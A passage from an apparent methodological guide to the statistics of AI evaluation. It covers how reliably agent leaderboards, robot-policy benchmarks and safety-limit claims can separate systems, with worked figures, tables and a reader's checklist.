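Because each leader is the best of several agents, its score is probably too high, and an ordinary test would find differences too readily. To correct for this, the reanalysis tests all pairs together. It shuffles the agents' labels within each task many times, calculates a t statistic for every pair, and records the largest one from each shuffle. These maximums show how large the biggest difference tends to be when all agents are equal. Two agents count as different only if their t statistic in the original data exceeds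 the 95th percentile of the maximums. Once some pairs pass, the threshold drops for the rest. In simulations with ten equal agents, this method wrongly found a difference in 3% to 6% of cases, compared with 11% to 24% when Holm's correction was applied only to the comparisons actually made.

The top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points in September 2024 and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. No pair in the top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed significantly either. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests agents that operate a computer, the top two entries stood apart from the rest, but no two entries adjacent in the ranking differed significantly.

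The test could separate agents whose scores were far enough apart. It had 80% power to detect a difference of about 6.3 points, and it put ten real entries spaced 5.7 points apart into ten separate tiers. But the largest gap between neighbours in the SWE-bench top ten was 1.4 points. The benchmark therefore provides almost no evidence about the order of neighbours, and it doesn't show that they are equally good.

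The number of tiers is uncertain. When Dong and colleagues redrew the tasks at random, the top ten agents split into two tiers in 59% of the redraws. The size of the top tier also depends on the correction for multiple comparisons. Dong and colleagues' method puts 23 of the top 30 agents in the top tier. On slightly earlier data, Liu and colleagues found 8 agents in the top tier with no correction and 19 with Holm's correction over all 435 pairs.

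Two agents in the same tier can differ significantly from each other, because the procedure compares each agent only with the leader. Tiers are useful as a warning about close ranks, but the boundary between tiers does not mark a jump in ability.

### Stricter tests for the same patches

A benchmark's own tests can accept faulty patches. The SWE-ABS project rechecked the top 30 agents' accepted patches with stronger tests, and Dong and colleagues used the results to rescore the leaderboard. The stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted patches (range across agents: 10.8% to 23.2%). Rescoring changed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose original scores had differed.

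When Dong and colleagues removed the same share of each agent's passes at random, about eight pairs also reversed, with a 95% range of 4 to 11. Any disturbance of this size would therefore produce about as many reversals, so the original eight don't show that the official tests ranked those pairs wrongly. No neighbouring pair differed significantly under the stronger tests either.

The stronger tests shrank the top tier from 23 agents to five. Among the 18 agents that dropped out, only one of the 153 pairs differed significantly. A better grader can therefore show which group is ahead without establishing the order within it. This assumes that SWE-ABS's tests are correct, and Dong and colleagues had no per-agent data on correct patches that the tests wrongly reject.

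*UTBoost* (2025), an earlier recheck, had a similar outcome. It added tests to SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 48.33% to 46.33%, but it stayed first. Further down, an IBM agent dropped from 71 solved tasks to 67 and swapped places with the agent just below it, which stayed at 69. A difference of two tasks was too small to rank them reliably before or after the change.

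### Different weights and different graders

Huang asked whether the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified would keep their order if each of the 12 software repositories counted equally. The new weights changed 31 of the 45 gaps between pairs of agents by at least 2 points. One agent had solved 78.8% of the tasks, against 79.2% for a leader, but moved ahead of that leader with the new weights, 78.0% to 76.8%. Both agents' intervals run from about 69% to 84%, so this reversal is weak evidence that either agent is better.

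Huang classed 39 of the 45 pairs as "underpowered", five as stable and one as sensitive to the weights. A pair was "underpowered" if the interval for the gap included zero or the gap was under 2 points. This label does not come from a power calculation, and more data might only confirm that the gap is small. The five stable pairs are also uncertain, because none of the 45 gaps was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

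The ranking of agents can change with the grader. AgentRewardBench contains recorded attempts at web tasks, with verdicts from human experts and automatic graders. Huang analyzed 1,302 attempts by four agents. The agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under the experts' verdicts, but the agent using GPT-4o ranked first under those of a GPT-4o-mini judge. The judge passed 18% of the attempts that the experts had failed, and it overestimated the overall success rate by 7.9 percentage points. A program that checked the outcome underestimated the success rate by 8.6 points and failed 42% of the attempts that the experts had passed.

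On the three groups of tasks that all four agents had attempted, the experts' verdicts put the top two agents only 2.4 points apart (30.0% and 27.6%), so a small difference in the judge's bias between the two could change their order.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0 in August 2026

An analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0's public results in August 2026 covered 26 agents and 52,104 attempts at 89 tasks. A task-clustered bootstrap gave intervals about twice as wide as those calculated by treating all attempts as independent. For 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbouring agents in the ranking, the results did not establish which agent was better. The agents ranked fifth to thirteenth were within five points of one another.

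Across all 325 pairs, however, 77% differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons with the *Benjamini–Hochberg method*, which limits the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. The other 23% are labeled "statistically equivalent", but the analysis tested only for differences and set no equivalence margin, so those pairs may still differ.

The same model's score also varied between scaffolds, by as much as 22 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The analysis concludes that users should focus on choosing a scaffold rather than on choosing between the top agents. The scaffold clearly matters, but the comparison is unfair. Sorting a table puts similar scores next to each other, so almost any other difference looks large beside the gap between neighbours. The data also included no scaffold that was run with several models, so the analysis could not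 measure how much the choice of model matters when the scaffold stays the same.

### Rankings that held up

Repeated experiments have reproduced some rankings almost exactly. In an early version of *Accelerate Bench*, Hy4-Preview ranked first, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash second and Hy3 last of eight agents in all three rounds. The third and fourth agents sometimes swapped places, and the fifth to seventh sometimes changed order among themselves. Kendall's τ between two rounds was 0.79 to 0.86, so two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed order.

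The next version of the benchmark compared 16 agents with a single scored run each. When the tasks were resampled, the intervals for the difference in score excluded zero for 64 of the 120 pairs of agents. Two agents using Claude models led, and among the agents below them, no difference between neighbours in the ranking was distinguishable from zero. These intervals do not include variation between runs, so some of the 64 differences may be less certain than they appear.

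Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues (2026), in *ArtifactArena*, had 21 language models design robots that try to push each other out of a simulated ring. They took each model's best robot and replayed the whole tournament on two separate sets of random starting positions, with 4,620 matches in each set. Of the 210 pairs of models, 201 kept their order, seven reversed and two ended with equal ratings. The top three stayed the same.

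This is strong evidence about the robots but not about the models that designed them. Tiwary and colleagues kept the designs fixed, and each robot was the best of many that its model had produced. If the models designed new robots, the ranking could change. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that even their published error bars, which include some variation between design runs, understate the uncertainty of the full procedure.

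Rankings can also stay the same when a model judge's individual verdicts change. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same answers from ten chat models ten times at temperature zero. On two sets of prompts, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, about 5% of the verdicts changed between any two repetitions. Yet the top model was the same every time, and so were the members of the top three and top five, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel over hundreds of prompts.

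Even so, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard and four of the nine on AlpacaEval 2 were unresolved. Ayyagari traced this mainly to the limited number of prompts, because a judge that always gave the same verdicts would have left just as many pairs unresolved. Other judges were less reliable. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard changed in more than half of the comparisons between repetitions.

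Switching judges had a larger effect than rerunning the same judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed about the order of roughly 13 of the 45 pairs on Arena-Hard. The judges may have differed in how they treated answers cut off by a length limit, which could explain some of the disagreement.

### Why wide gaps survive and narrow ones do not

The rankings can be stable overall even though the order of neighbouring agents is uncertain. If two agents' scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the gap between their mean scores has a standard deviation of 2.1 points with one run each and 0.95 points with five. The table shows how often fresh runs on the same tasks would put the worse agent ahead.

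| True gap | One run each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 46% | 42% |
| 1 point | 32% | 15% |
| 2 points | 17% | 1.8% |
| 5 points | 0.9% | Almost never |

A gap of 0.2 points, or one task in 500, is almost as likely to reverse as to hold, even with five runs, while a gap of 5 points hardly ever reverses.

Measures of agreement between whole rankings mostly reflect pairs of agents that are far apart in the table. A table of 21 agents has 210 pairs, and only 20 of them are neighbours. If a second experiment with ten agents swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on, every agent would change rank, but Kendall's τ between the two rankings would still be 0.78. A benchmark with a high correlation can therefore separate strong agents from weak ones but may not be able to separate first from second.

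Liu and colleagues show the effect of gap size by applying the same test to four sets of SWE-bench tasks.

| Set | Tasks | Agents compared | Average gap between neighbours | Neighbouring pairs resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 30 | 0.3 points | 0 of 29 |
| Lite | 299 | 30 | 0.7 | 0 of 29 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 12 | 1.7 | 0 of 11 |
| Test | 2,294 | 24 | 2.3 | 14 of 23 |

Most neighbouring pairs on the Test set can be told apart because it has more tasks and its agents' scores range from 0.2% to 52.6%. The median gap between neighbours is 42 tasks, or 1.8 points. On a 500-task benchmark, a 1.8-point gap would be only 9 tasks, while a typical pair on Verified would need a gap of 17 to be told apart.

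As leading agents improve, they increasingly solve the same tasks. On Verified, the top ten agents all solve the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all fail another 51, so only the remaining 164 can affect their order. Across all 134 submissions, 94% of the tasks are solved by some agents but not by others. The benchmark can therefore separate agents across the whole field but fail to rank the leaders.

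### Errors that more runs cannot remove

If a grader makes the same mistake in every run, averaging more runs reduces the random variation in the score but doesn't remove the mistake. The expected squared error of a score is b² + σ²/N, where b is the systematic error, σ the standard deviation between runs and N the number of runs. With a systematic error of 13 points and a σ of 1.5, going from one run to a hundred reduces the typical error only from 13.1 to 13.0 points.

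An error of about that size occurred on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Yangze Liu's *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined HAL's results on TAU-bench Airline, where agents change flight bookings for simulated customers. Nine models had run under two scaffolds, a general-purpose one and one built for the benchmark. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, the general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower.

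The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, either because the agent transferred the customer to a human or because the simulated customer sent a stop signal. The general scaffold usually sent a closing message and exited, often without triggering either. In those cases, the benchmark recorded a failure without checking the database. As a result, the grader checked 98% of attempts under the specialized scaffold but only 51% under the general one.

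Yangze Liu graded the missing attempts under the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agents. The general scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the 13-point gap disappeared. Among the 27 runs under the two scaffolds, 48 of the 351 pairs switched order. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because the correct outcome is an unchanged database. On tasks that require a change, the success rate rose from 28% to 33%, and the agents had made the required change in every attempt that newly passed. The general scaffold still trailed for seven of the nine models, but many of those gaps are too small to establish from these data.

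Hardy and colleagues also used HAL's results to estimate reliability for this benchmark, so some of the variation they attributed to scaffolds may have come from ungraded attempts.

Correcting a grader can also reorder a leaderboard that mixes old and new results. On τ²-bench, a later benchmark of customer-service agents, an announced fix to the banking tasks reversed the order of 4 of 136 pairs and moved one model from ninth place to joint fifth. Because of a separate fault, the regrading software misread four files of telecom results and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without an error message.

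Cost figures can also be wrong, which matters because buyers may choose by price when success rates don't show which of two agents is better. Dong and colleagues found that a typical run cost between $0.44 and $2.47 among four agents with list prices in Terminal-Bench 2.0's top tier. On HAL, the software had counted some model calls twice. Reported token use was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. By early November 2026, HAL's maintainers had confirmed the grading and cost errors and added warnings, but had not changed the archived numbers.

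Some systematic differences come from openly stated rules rather than mistakes. On Accelerate Bench, the provider's safety system stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three tasks, which the benchmark scored as zeros. With those zeros, Opus finished 8.0 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. *Accelerate Bench* calculates that Opus would have scored 65.2%, 2.2 points behind Sonnet, if Sonnet's results had replaced the zeros, as might happen in practice with a backup model.

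### A checklist for reading a leaderboard

1. **Identify what each row tested.** Look for the model, scaffold, settings and benchmark version. Compare two rows only if the same version of the grader scored both.
2. **Find the number of runs.** Check whether the score is an average or the best of several runs, and what the "±" means.
3. **Allow for selection.** If the leaders are close, expect the top score to fall on a repeat. With equal agents, the average excess is about 1.5 standard errors for ten agents, 2.0 for thirty and 2.5 for a hundred.
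4. **Count the tasks that only one agent solved.** If there are D such tasks in one run each, a gap smaller than about 2√D tasks is unresolved. This rule is for one comparison chosen in advance, so comparing many pairs requires a larger gap.
5. **Be cautious if there are no results for individual tasks.** On a benchmark of about 500 tasks, treat a gap of a few points as unresolved.
6. **Check how the tiers were made.** Look for the test, the correction for multiple comparisons and how often the tiers change when the tasks are redrawn.
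7. **Ask for an equivalence margin before accepting a tie.** A large p-value is not enough.
8. **Check what share of attempts was graded.** Find out how the benchmark counted crashes, timeouts and refusals, and whether they affected one agent more than another.
9. **Retest the finalists if the choice matters.** Run the few best candidates again on tasks like the intended work, with the scaffold that will be used in practice.

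## Comparing robot policies from few attempts

A developer can run hundreds of attempts by a software agent at once, but a robot arm makes one attempt at a time, and somebody has to put the objects back after each one. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026), which describes a simulator for factory work, adds that attempts take up an operator's attention and that failures can damage the robot or its surroundings. Robotics researchers therefore often compare policies using only 10 or 20 attempts per task.

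Most of the policies in these comparisons are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

### Attempts that depend on one another

A robot's physical starting conditions never repeat exactly. An operator may put a cup back a centimetre to the left, the light changes during the day, and grippers wear out. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a public benchmark on a real robot arm, shows how much a small change can matter. The arm moved objects from one bin to another. In some attempts the camera was on the same side as the destination bin, and in others it was on the opposite side, where the source bin partly hid the destination. The policy GR00T had a completion rate of 57.8% in the first arrangement and 35.6% in the second. Another policy, OpenPI, had rates of 51.1% and 45.0%, so GR00T led by about 7 points in the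 first arrangement and trailed by about 9 in the second.

Results from the same session also tend to be similar. Each PhAIL attempt involves several objects and about 4.4 timed placements. The times within an attempt had an intraclass correlation of about 0.7, so by the formula for grouped tasks, 4.4 placements provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones.

The dependence is stronger when nobody resets the scene. In HolidayFactory's tasks, each job starts from the state the last one left, so a badly placed part can spoil the next job. If jobs were independent, a policy that succeeds at 95% of them would complete 20 in a row 36% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% would do so 82% of the time. Because the jobs are not independent, Lee and colleagues treat each whole run, rather than each job, as one observation.

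A language model that controls a robot may learn from its earlier attempts. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several models balance a simulated pendulum and keep a ball in the air with flippers. Most models did about equally well on their first attempts, but the newer ones improved much more on later attempts. A model's average result over a session therefore reflects both initial skill and learning, and it depends on how many attempts the session contained.

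### What "three seeds" may mean

A robotics paper that reports "three seeds" may have done any of the following:

- trained three policies from fresh random starts
- trained one policy and tested it from three new sets of starting positions
- trained one policy and replayed the same starting positions three times

Only the first measures how much the training method's results vary. The last shows little more than how repeatable the simulator and the policy are.

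Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) used the last design in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*. They tested six released policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows instructions such as putting a plate on a stove. Each policy made three passes over the same 2,000 starting positions, with seeds 1, 7 and 42. They warn that the spread across the three passes is not a confidence interval and does not measure training uncertainty.

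The policy UnifoLM-VLA-0 scored 97.92%, with a standard deviation of only 0.06 points between passes. But if the 2,000 starting positions are a sample of the positions that could have occurred, that sampling alone could contribute a standard error of up to √(0.979 × 0.021/2,000), or 0.32 points. The six policies' averages span only 1.58 points, and Wang and colleagues do not rank policies with adjacent scores when the gap is no larger than the variation between passes.

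Changing where objects start can affect scores far more than repeating the same attempts. CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, gives a robot chains of five instructions and counts how many it completes. In training, the blocks on the table start anywhere within a range, but the official test always puts them in the same places. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) redrew the blocks' positions from the training range, changing nothing else. The score of the policy X-VLA fell from 4.17 completed instructions to 3.14, and the 95% interval for the drop was 0.89 to 1.16. The scores of two weaker policies fell by 0.75 and 0.50, so the three kept their order but the gaps between them shrank. When they kept the official positions and drew new chains of instructions, the scores changed by at most 0.11.

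On LIBERO, testing three policies from new starting positions produced by the official generator changed their success rates by less than one percentage point. LIBERO's fixed positions therefore seem to represent the generator's output well, though the generator covers a narrow range of scenes.

Even an exact replay of a simulated trial can give a different result on another computer. Jiang and colleagues ran one LIBERO task with the same policy, seed and starting position on two types of processor. The simulated physics differed slightly from the first step onward. Contact between a bowl and the table amplified the difference, which appeared in the camera images by step 54, the policy's actions by step 58 and the recorded outcome by step 88. Repeats on the same machine were identical.

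### Ten attempts and a hundred

For a success rate near 50%, ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of ±1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/10), or about ±31 percentage points. A hundred attempts give ±10. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, includes these figures as a warning about its own results, which rest on ten attempts per task. Near 90% success, the margins are about ±19 and ±6 points, though the Wilson interval is more accurate with so few attempts.

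An estimate of the difference between two policies' success rates is less precise than an estimate of either rate alone. Suppose one policy succeeds in eight of ten attempts and another in three of ten. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two success counts, gives a p-value of 0.07, so even this 50-percentage-point difference is not significant at the 5% level.

The power formula gives about 90 attempts per policy for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 70%, and about 385 for a rise from 50% to 60%. Yang and colleagues recommend at least 100 attempts per task to distinguish policies that differ by less than 10 percentage points. That is too few on a single task, because 100 attempts per policy are likely to reveal only gaps of about 20 points or more.

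Totals over many tasks are much more precise. The best policy on RoboLab, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of its 1,200 attempts across 120 tasks, with a margin of error of at most ±2.5 points for that set of tasks. It led the next policy by 12.5 points, so it clearly ranks first.

However, the total can hide changes on individual tasks. Berman and colleagues gave language models eleven navigation tasks with a four-legged robot and found that the composite scores of Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 had roughly levelled off. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, the score for correcting an incomplete turn rose by 24 points, while the score for getting around invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%. They describe single-task results as noisy, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

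Simulation makes it practical to run many attempts, but this helps only if it ranks policies in the same order as real-world tests. Four of RoboLab's policies also have ratings from RoboArena, which compares policies on physical robots, and both put the four in the same order. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ordering of four policies would match 1 time in 24.

### Records that published averages can and cannot prove

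In March 2026 alone, 79 new papers reported results on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark. Most such papers give only an average success rate, but a paired test requires data on which attempts each policy passed. Jiang and colleagues worked out what a reader can still conclude from the averages.

Suppose the previous record on a LIBERO suite is 480 successes in 500 attempts, and a new policy achieves 490. Whether this lead is statistically significant depends on how the two policies' failures overlap. At one extreme, the new policy fails only where the old one also failed. The two then differ on just 10 attempts, all favouring the new policy, and the lead is clearly significant. At the other extreme, the old policy's 20 failures and the new policy's 10 have no attempts in common. The policies then differ on 30 attempts, split 20 to 10 in the new policy's favour, and the variance of the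 gap is as large as these success rates allow.

Jiang and colleagues calculate both extremes. If L is the lead in successes and Q measures the variation in the attempt-by-attempt differences, a one-sided test at the 5% level finds the lead significant when:

L > 1.645 × √(S/(S − 1)) × √Q

S is the number of attempts per task. For pass-or-fail results, Q is close to the number of attempts on which the two policies differ. If L is too small even with the lowest possible Q, no set of results with those averages could be significant. If L is large enough even with the highest possible Q, every such set is significant. Otherwise, the averages alone are not enough to determine whether the results are significant.

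The table applies their formulas to three invented records, using each benchmark's usual number of attempts. SimplerEnv simulates real robot setups, and RoboCasa simulates kitchen tasks.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Previous record | Never significant below | Always significant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LIBERO suite | 500 | 96% | 0.6 points | 2.0 points |
| SimplerEnv | 96 | 75% | 3.1 | 11.5 |
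| RoboCasa | 1,200 | 50% | 0.25 | 4.75 |

For each published claim of a record result, Jiang and colleagues compared the new policy with the previous best as reported in the new policy's own paper. They could prove that the difference was statistically significant for 19.8% of the claims on LIBERO, 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots.

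These shares do not mean that 80% of LIBERO records are false. For many of the other claims, averages cannot settle whether the improvement was real, but the attempt-by-attempt results might show that it was. Even a lead that could not reach significance may reflect a small true gain. The differences between benchmarks are also weak evidence of how careful researchers are. RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 have fewer published results, so their successive records lie further apart, and large gaps are easier to prove.

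Some of the provable gains may still be misleading. LIBERO has no separate validation set, so a developer can test several saved versions of a policy on the official tasks and report the best result. Jiang and colleagues did this openly with a small policy of their own, and its average over four suites rose from 95.1% to 97.6%. At scores that high, a 2.5-point gain would usually count as provably significant, because the test accounts for chance in one comparison but doesn't correct for choosing the best of several versions.

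The same small policy could not read instructions. It received a task number instead, and still came within a point of the best published result on three of the four suites. A significant lead on LIBERO is therefore weak evidence of better language understanding.

Papers could avoid most of the uncertainty by publishing the outcome of every attempt, which would let anyone run the paired test.

### Replacing pass or fail with a time curve

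Physical tests have far fewer attempts than simulated ones, and reporting is no better. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on real-robot policies from 2023 to 2025 and found that 10 to 20 attempts per condition was most common. None of the papers reported confidence intervals or paired tests. Total attempts were sometimes much higher, such as about 3,000 for RT-1, an early Google policy. A paper with that many attempts may support an overall comparison even if its results for single tasks are very uncertain.

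To get more information from each attempt, PhAIL records how long every placement took. The result for each policy is a *time-to-success curve*, which shows the share of placements completed within any given time. If the robot drops an object where it cannot recover it, the time counts as infinite, so the curve levels off below 100%. If time runs out, the placement counts as unfinished, with a true time longer than the one observed.

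The experiment compared OpenPI, GR00T and two smaller policies, ACT and SmolVLA, on wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. All four had trained on the same 449 demonstrations. They made 599 attempts in total, and people operating the same arm by remote control made another 396. SmolVLA was clearly the worst. The order of the other three depended on how Arkhangelskiy summarized the curves:

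| Summary of the curve | OpenPI | GR00T | ACT | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed within 30 seconds | 47% | 51% | 44% | GR00T |
| Average time, capped at 240 seconds | 77.7 s | 77.2 s | 100.9 s | GR00T |
| Speed relative to a human, averaged over objects | 13.8% | 13.3% | 10.5% | OpenPI |
| Chance of being faster than a human | 10.0% | 9.5% | 13.4% | ACT |

The changes between OpenPI and GR00T are probably noise, since their intervals overlap almost entirely. ACT's move from last of the three to first is better explained by its uneven speed. It finished more placements very quickly but was slow on the rest, so its curve crosses the other two. The human operators were about seven times as fast as the best policy, and only a policy's quickest placements could beat them. When Arkhangelskiy compared the three policies in pairs, each had close to a 50% chance of being faster than the other.

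A user who needs a steady flow of parts would choose a policy by its average completion time, but a user who can hand slow cases to a person may care more about the share completed quickly.

### Does a curve test need 30 times fewer attempts?

To test whether two policies differ, PhAIL uses the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, the largest vertical distance between their curves at any time. It calculates this distance for each of the four objects and averages the results. It then uses a bootstrap that redraws whole attempts to estimate how often chance would produce an average that large.

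Arkhangelskiy estimates that this test needs 25 to 45 attempts per policy and object to separate the three closest pairs, whereas a binary test needs 600 to 1,500, which he describes as roughly a 30-fold reduction. The comparison has several problems.

The two figures refer to differences of different sizes. The binary figure is for a gap of 5 percentage points in success rate, while the average distances between the curves were 12 to 18 points. The binary figure comes from this formula, where d is the share of paired attempts with different outcomes and δ is the gap:

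N = [ 1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²) ]² / δ²

With δ = 0.05 and d between 0.10 and 0.25, the formula gives about 310 to 780 pairs, half of what the paper states. With δ = 0.15 and d between 0.15 and 0.25, it gives 50 to 85 pairs. The binary figure applies to each object separately. The curve test combines all four objects, which a binary test could also do. The curve test also uses all 4.4 placements in an attempt, while the formula uses one result per attempt.

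The curve test's real advantage is that it looks for the time at which the policies differ most, so a gap of 15 points between curves is not the same as a gap of 15 points in success within 30 seconds. Arkhangelskiy also made a fairer comparison by applying both tests to the same recorded attempts. He repeatedly drew 30 attempts per policy and object and checked how often each test found a difference. Averaged over all six pairs of policies, the curve test found one 90% of the time, compared with 66% for success within 60 seconds and 55% for success within 30 seconds. On the three closest pairs, it found differences two to six times as often.

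Even these rates are probably too high. The redrawn attempts came from the original sample, so the calculation treats any chance gap in that sample as a real difference. Chance gaps don't cancel out, because the largest distance between two curves can never be negative. By a rough calculation, two equally good policies tested this often would show an average distance of at least 10 points. When no difference exists, the test gives false positives in 4% to 8% of checks, close to the intended 5%.

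The experiment also covers only one robot station, one type of task and four policies. Arkhangelskiy acknowledges that the 30-fold figure depends on his choice of binary test and the shapes of these curves. The evidence supports recording times rather than only successes, but it doesn't justify planning for only a thirtieth as many attempts.

A significant result from the curve test doesn't show which policy is better. Arkhangelskiy constructs three curves for which the largest gap favours A over B, B over C and C over A. To rank policies, an evaluator still has to choose a summary, such as average time, and calculate an interval for the difference.

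### Blinded and interleaved attempts

Suppose two equally good policies succeed 70% of the time in the morning but only 50% in the afternoon, after the gripper has started to slip. A laboratory that tests one policy in the morning and the other in the afternoon will find a 20-point gap, but if it alternates them throughout the day, both will average 60%.

Alternating policies in a fixed order can still favour one of them, so a random order is better. In a simple design, the evaluator sets up a starting position and runs every policy from it once in random order, restoring the position between attempts, before moving to the next position. Because the policies share starting positions, their results can also be compared with a paired test.

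Operators can also influence results, for instance by placing an object more carefully for the policy they expect to win or by stopping its rival sooner. PhAIL's software therefore chose the next policy at random and did not tell the operator which one it was. The operator could intervene only to stop the robot for safety. The blinding was incomplete because the person who later checked the videos could recognize policies by how the robot moved.

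The Toyota Research Institute set the most demanding standard in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study of policies trained on many tasks at once. Arkhangelskiy says the study compared policies blind and within the same session, with 50 real or 200 simulated attempts per condition. It reported Bayesian intervals for success rates and corrected its tests for multiple comparisons. Near 50% success, the margin of error is still about ±14 percentage points with 50 attempts and ±7 with 200. On a single task, the smallest gaps the study could reliably detect would be about 28 and 14 points, so it would have to combine tasks to detect smaller differences between policies.

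*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit and colleagues, 2024) also recommends reporting the starting conditions, the exact criteria for success, measures other than the success rate, and how the policies failed. Descriptions of failures are especially useful with few attempts, because a buyer can act on differences in how policies fail even when the success rates are too uncertain to rank them. In PhAIL, ACT never triggered a safety stop but lost the most objects outside the bins, while SmolVLA triggered a safety stop in about an eighth of its attempts.

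### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

Adding attempts until an ordinary test becomes significant raises the false positive rate. A *sequential test* lets the evaluator check after every attempt, because its threshold accounts for the repeated checks.

One simple sequential test works like a bet. The evaluator runs the old and new policies in pairs and ignores pairs in which both succeed or both fail. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 whenever only the new policy succeeds and by 0.5 whenever only the old one does. If the policies are equally good, these two outcomes are equally likely, so the stake stays the same on average. A fair bet like this has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying its stake by 20. An evaluator who declares the new policy better only when the stake reaches 20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, however often they check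 the results.

The evaluator can also give up if the stake falls to 0.2. If the new policy's true win rate is 75% among pairs with a winner, the evaluator wrongly gives up at most 20% of the time, so the test has at least 80% power. A conventional test with the same guarantees needs 23 pairs with a winner. The sequential test stops after an average of about 19 if the new policy is that much better, and about 12 if the two policies are equal. If a quarter of all pairs have a winner, those averages correspond to roughly 75 and 48 pairs in total, compared with 92 for the conventional test. In an unlucky sequence, however, the sequential test can continue well past 92 pairs.

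*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder et al., 2025) introduces a more efficient test for comparing two robot policies. The evaluator sets a maximum number of attempts in advance. The method then calculates which combinations of the two policies' success counts should end the test at each point, spreading the permitted 5% chance of a false positive over the whole schedule. That limit holds whatever success rate two equal policies share. Snyder and colleagues report that the test needs up to about a third fewer attempts than earlier sequential tests. The savings are largest in close comparisons, because almost any sequential test ends early when the difference is clear. They caution that 20 to 30 real attempts are usually too few for a significant result.

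Their test handles success-or-failure outcomes, and a 2026 follow-up covers continuous outcomes such as partial credit. Lee and colleagues point out that either kind of test must account for jobs whose outcomes depend on earlier ones. In a factory run without resets, the evaluator should update the test after each complete run, not after each job. When attempts are separate, randomizing the order within each pair keeps the comparison fair even if conditions drift during the day, because a worn gripper is then equally likely to hurt either policy.

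## What safety claims need from repeated runs

A safety claim usually compares an agent with a limit, whereas a ranking compares agents with one another. Even the safest of ten agents may cause harm too often, or all ten may be safe enough. For example, a factory can use a sequential test to learn which of two robot arms drops fewer parts, but the result doesn't show whether either arm is safe to run next to people.

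Safety claims take three main forms:

| Claim | What to measure | The evidence supports it if |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful behavior is rarer than a limit | Rate of harm | The upper end of the interval is below the limit |
| A dangerous ability is below a threshold | Success when the evaluator tries hard to bring the ability out | The upper end is below the threshold |
| A new version is no less safe than the last | New version's harm rate minus the old one's | The upper end is below a margin fixed in advance |

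The upper end of the interval matters for a safety claim because the more serious mistake is to call an unsafe agent safe. An estimate below the limit is not enough, since an agent whose true rate is exactly at the limit would produce one about half the time. Evaluators therefore often use a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the same as the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval. To show that an agent breaks the limit, they need the lower end to be above it. If the limit falls inside the interval, the test can't establish whether the agent meets it.

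### No harm in n attempts

Suppose an agent causes harm in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. One attempt is clean with probability 1 − p, so n attempts are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

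| Clean attempts | Highest rate still plausible | Expected harms in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 450,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| About 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Five clean attempts are too few to rule out that an agent causes harm almost half the time. The agent may well be harmless, since the bounds are not estimates of how often it causes harm. Even a harm rate of one in a million gives a 63% chance of at least one harm in a million uses.

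If one harm occurs in n attempts, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes 473 attempts instead of 299. Running 299 attempts and extending the test to 473 if one harm appears gives the agent two chances to pass, so an agent with a true rate of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

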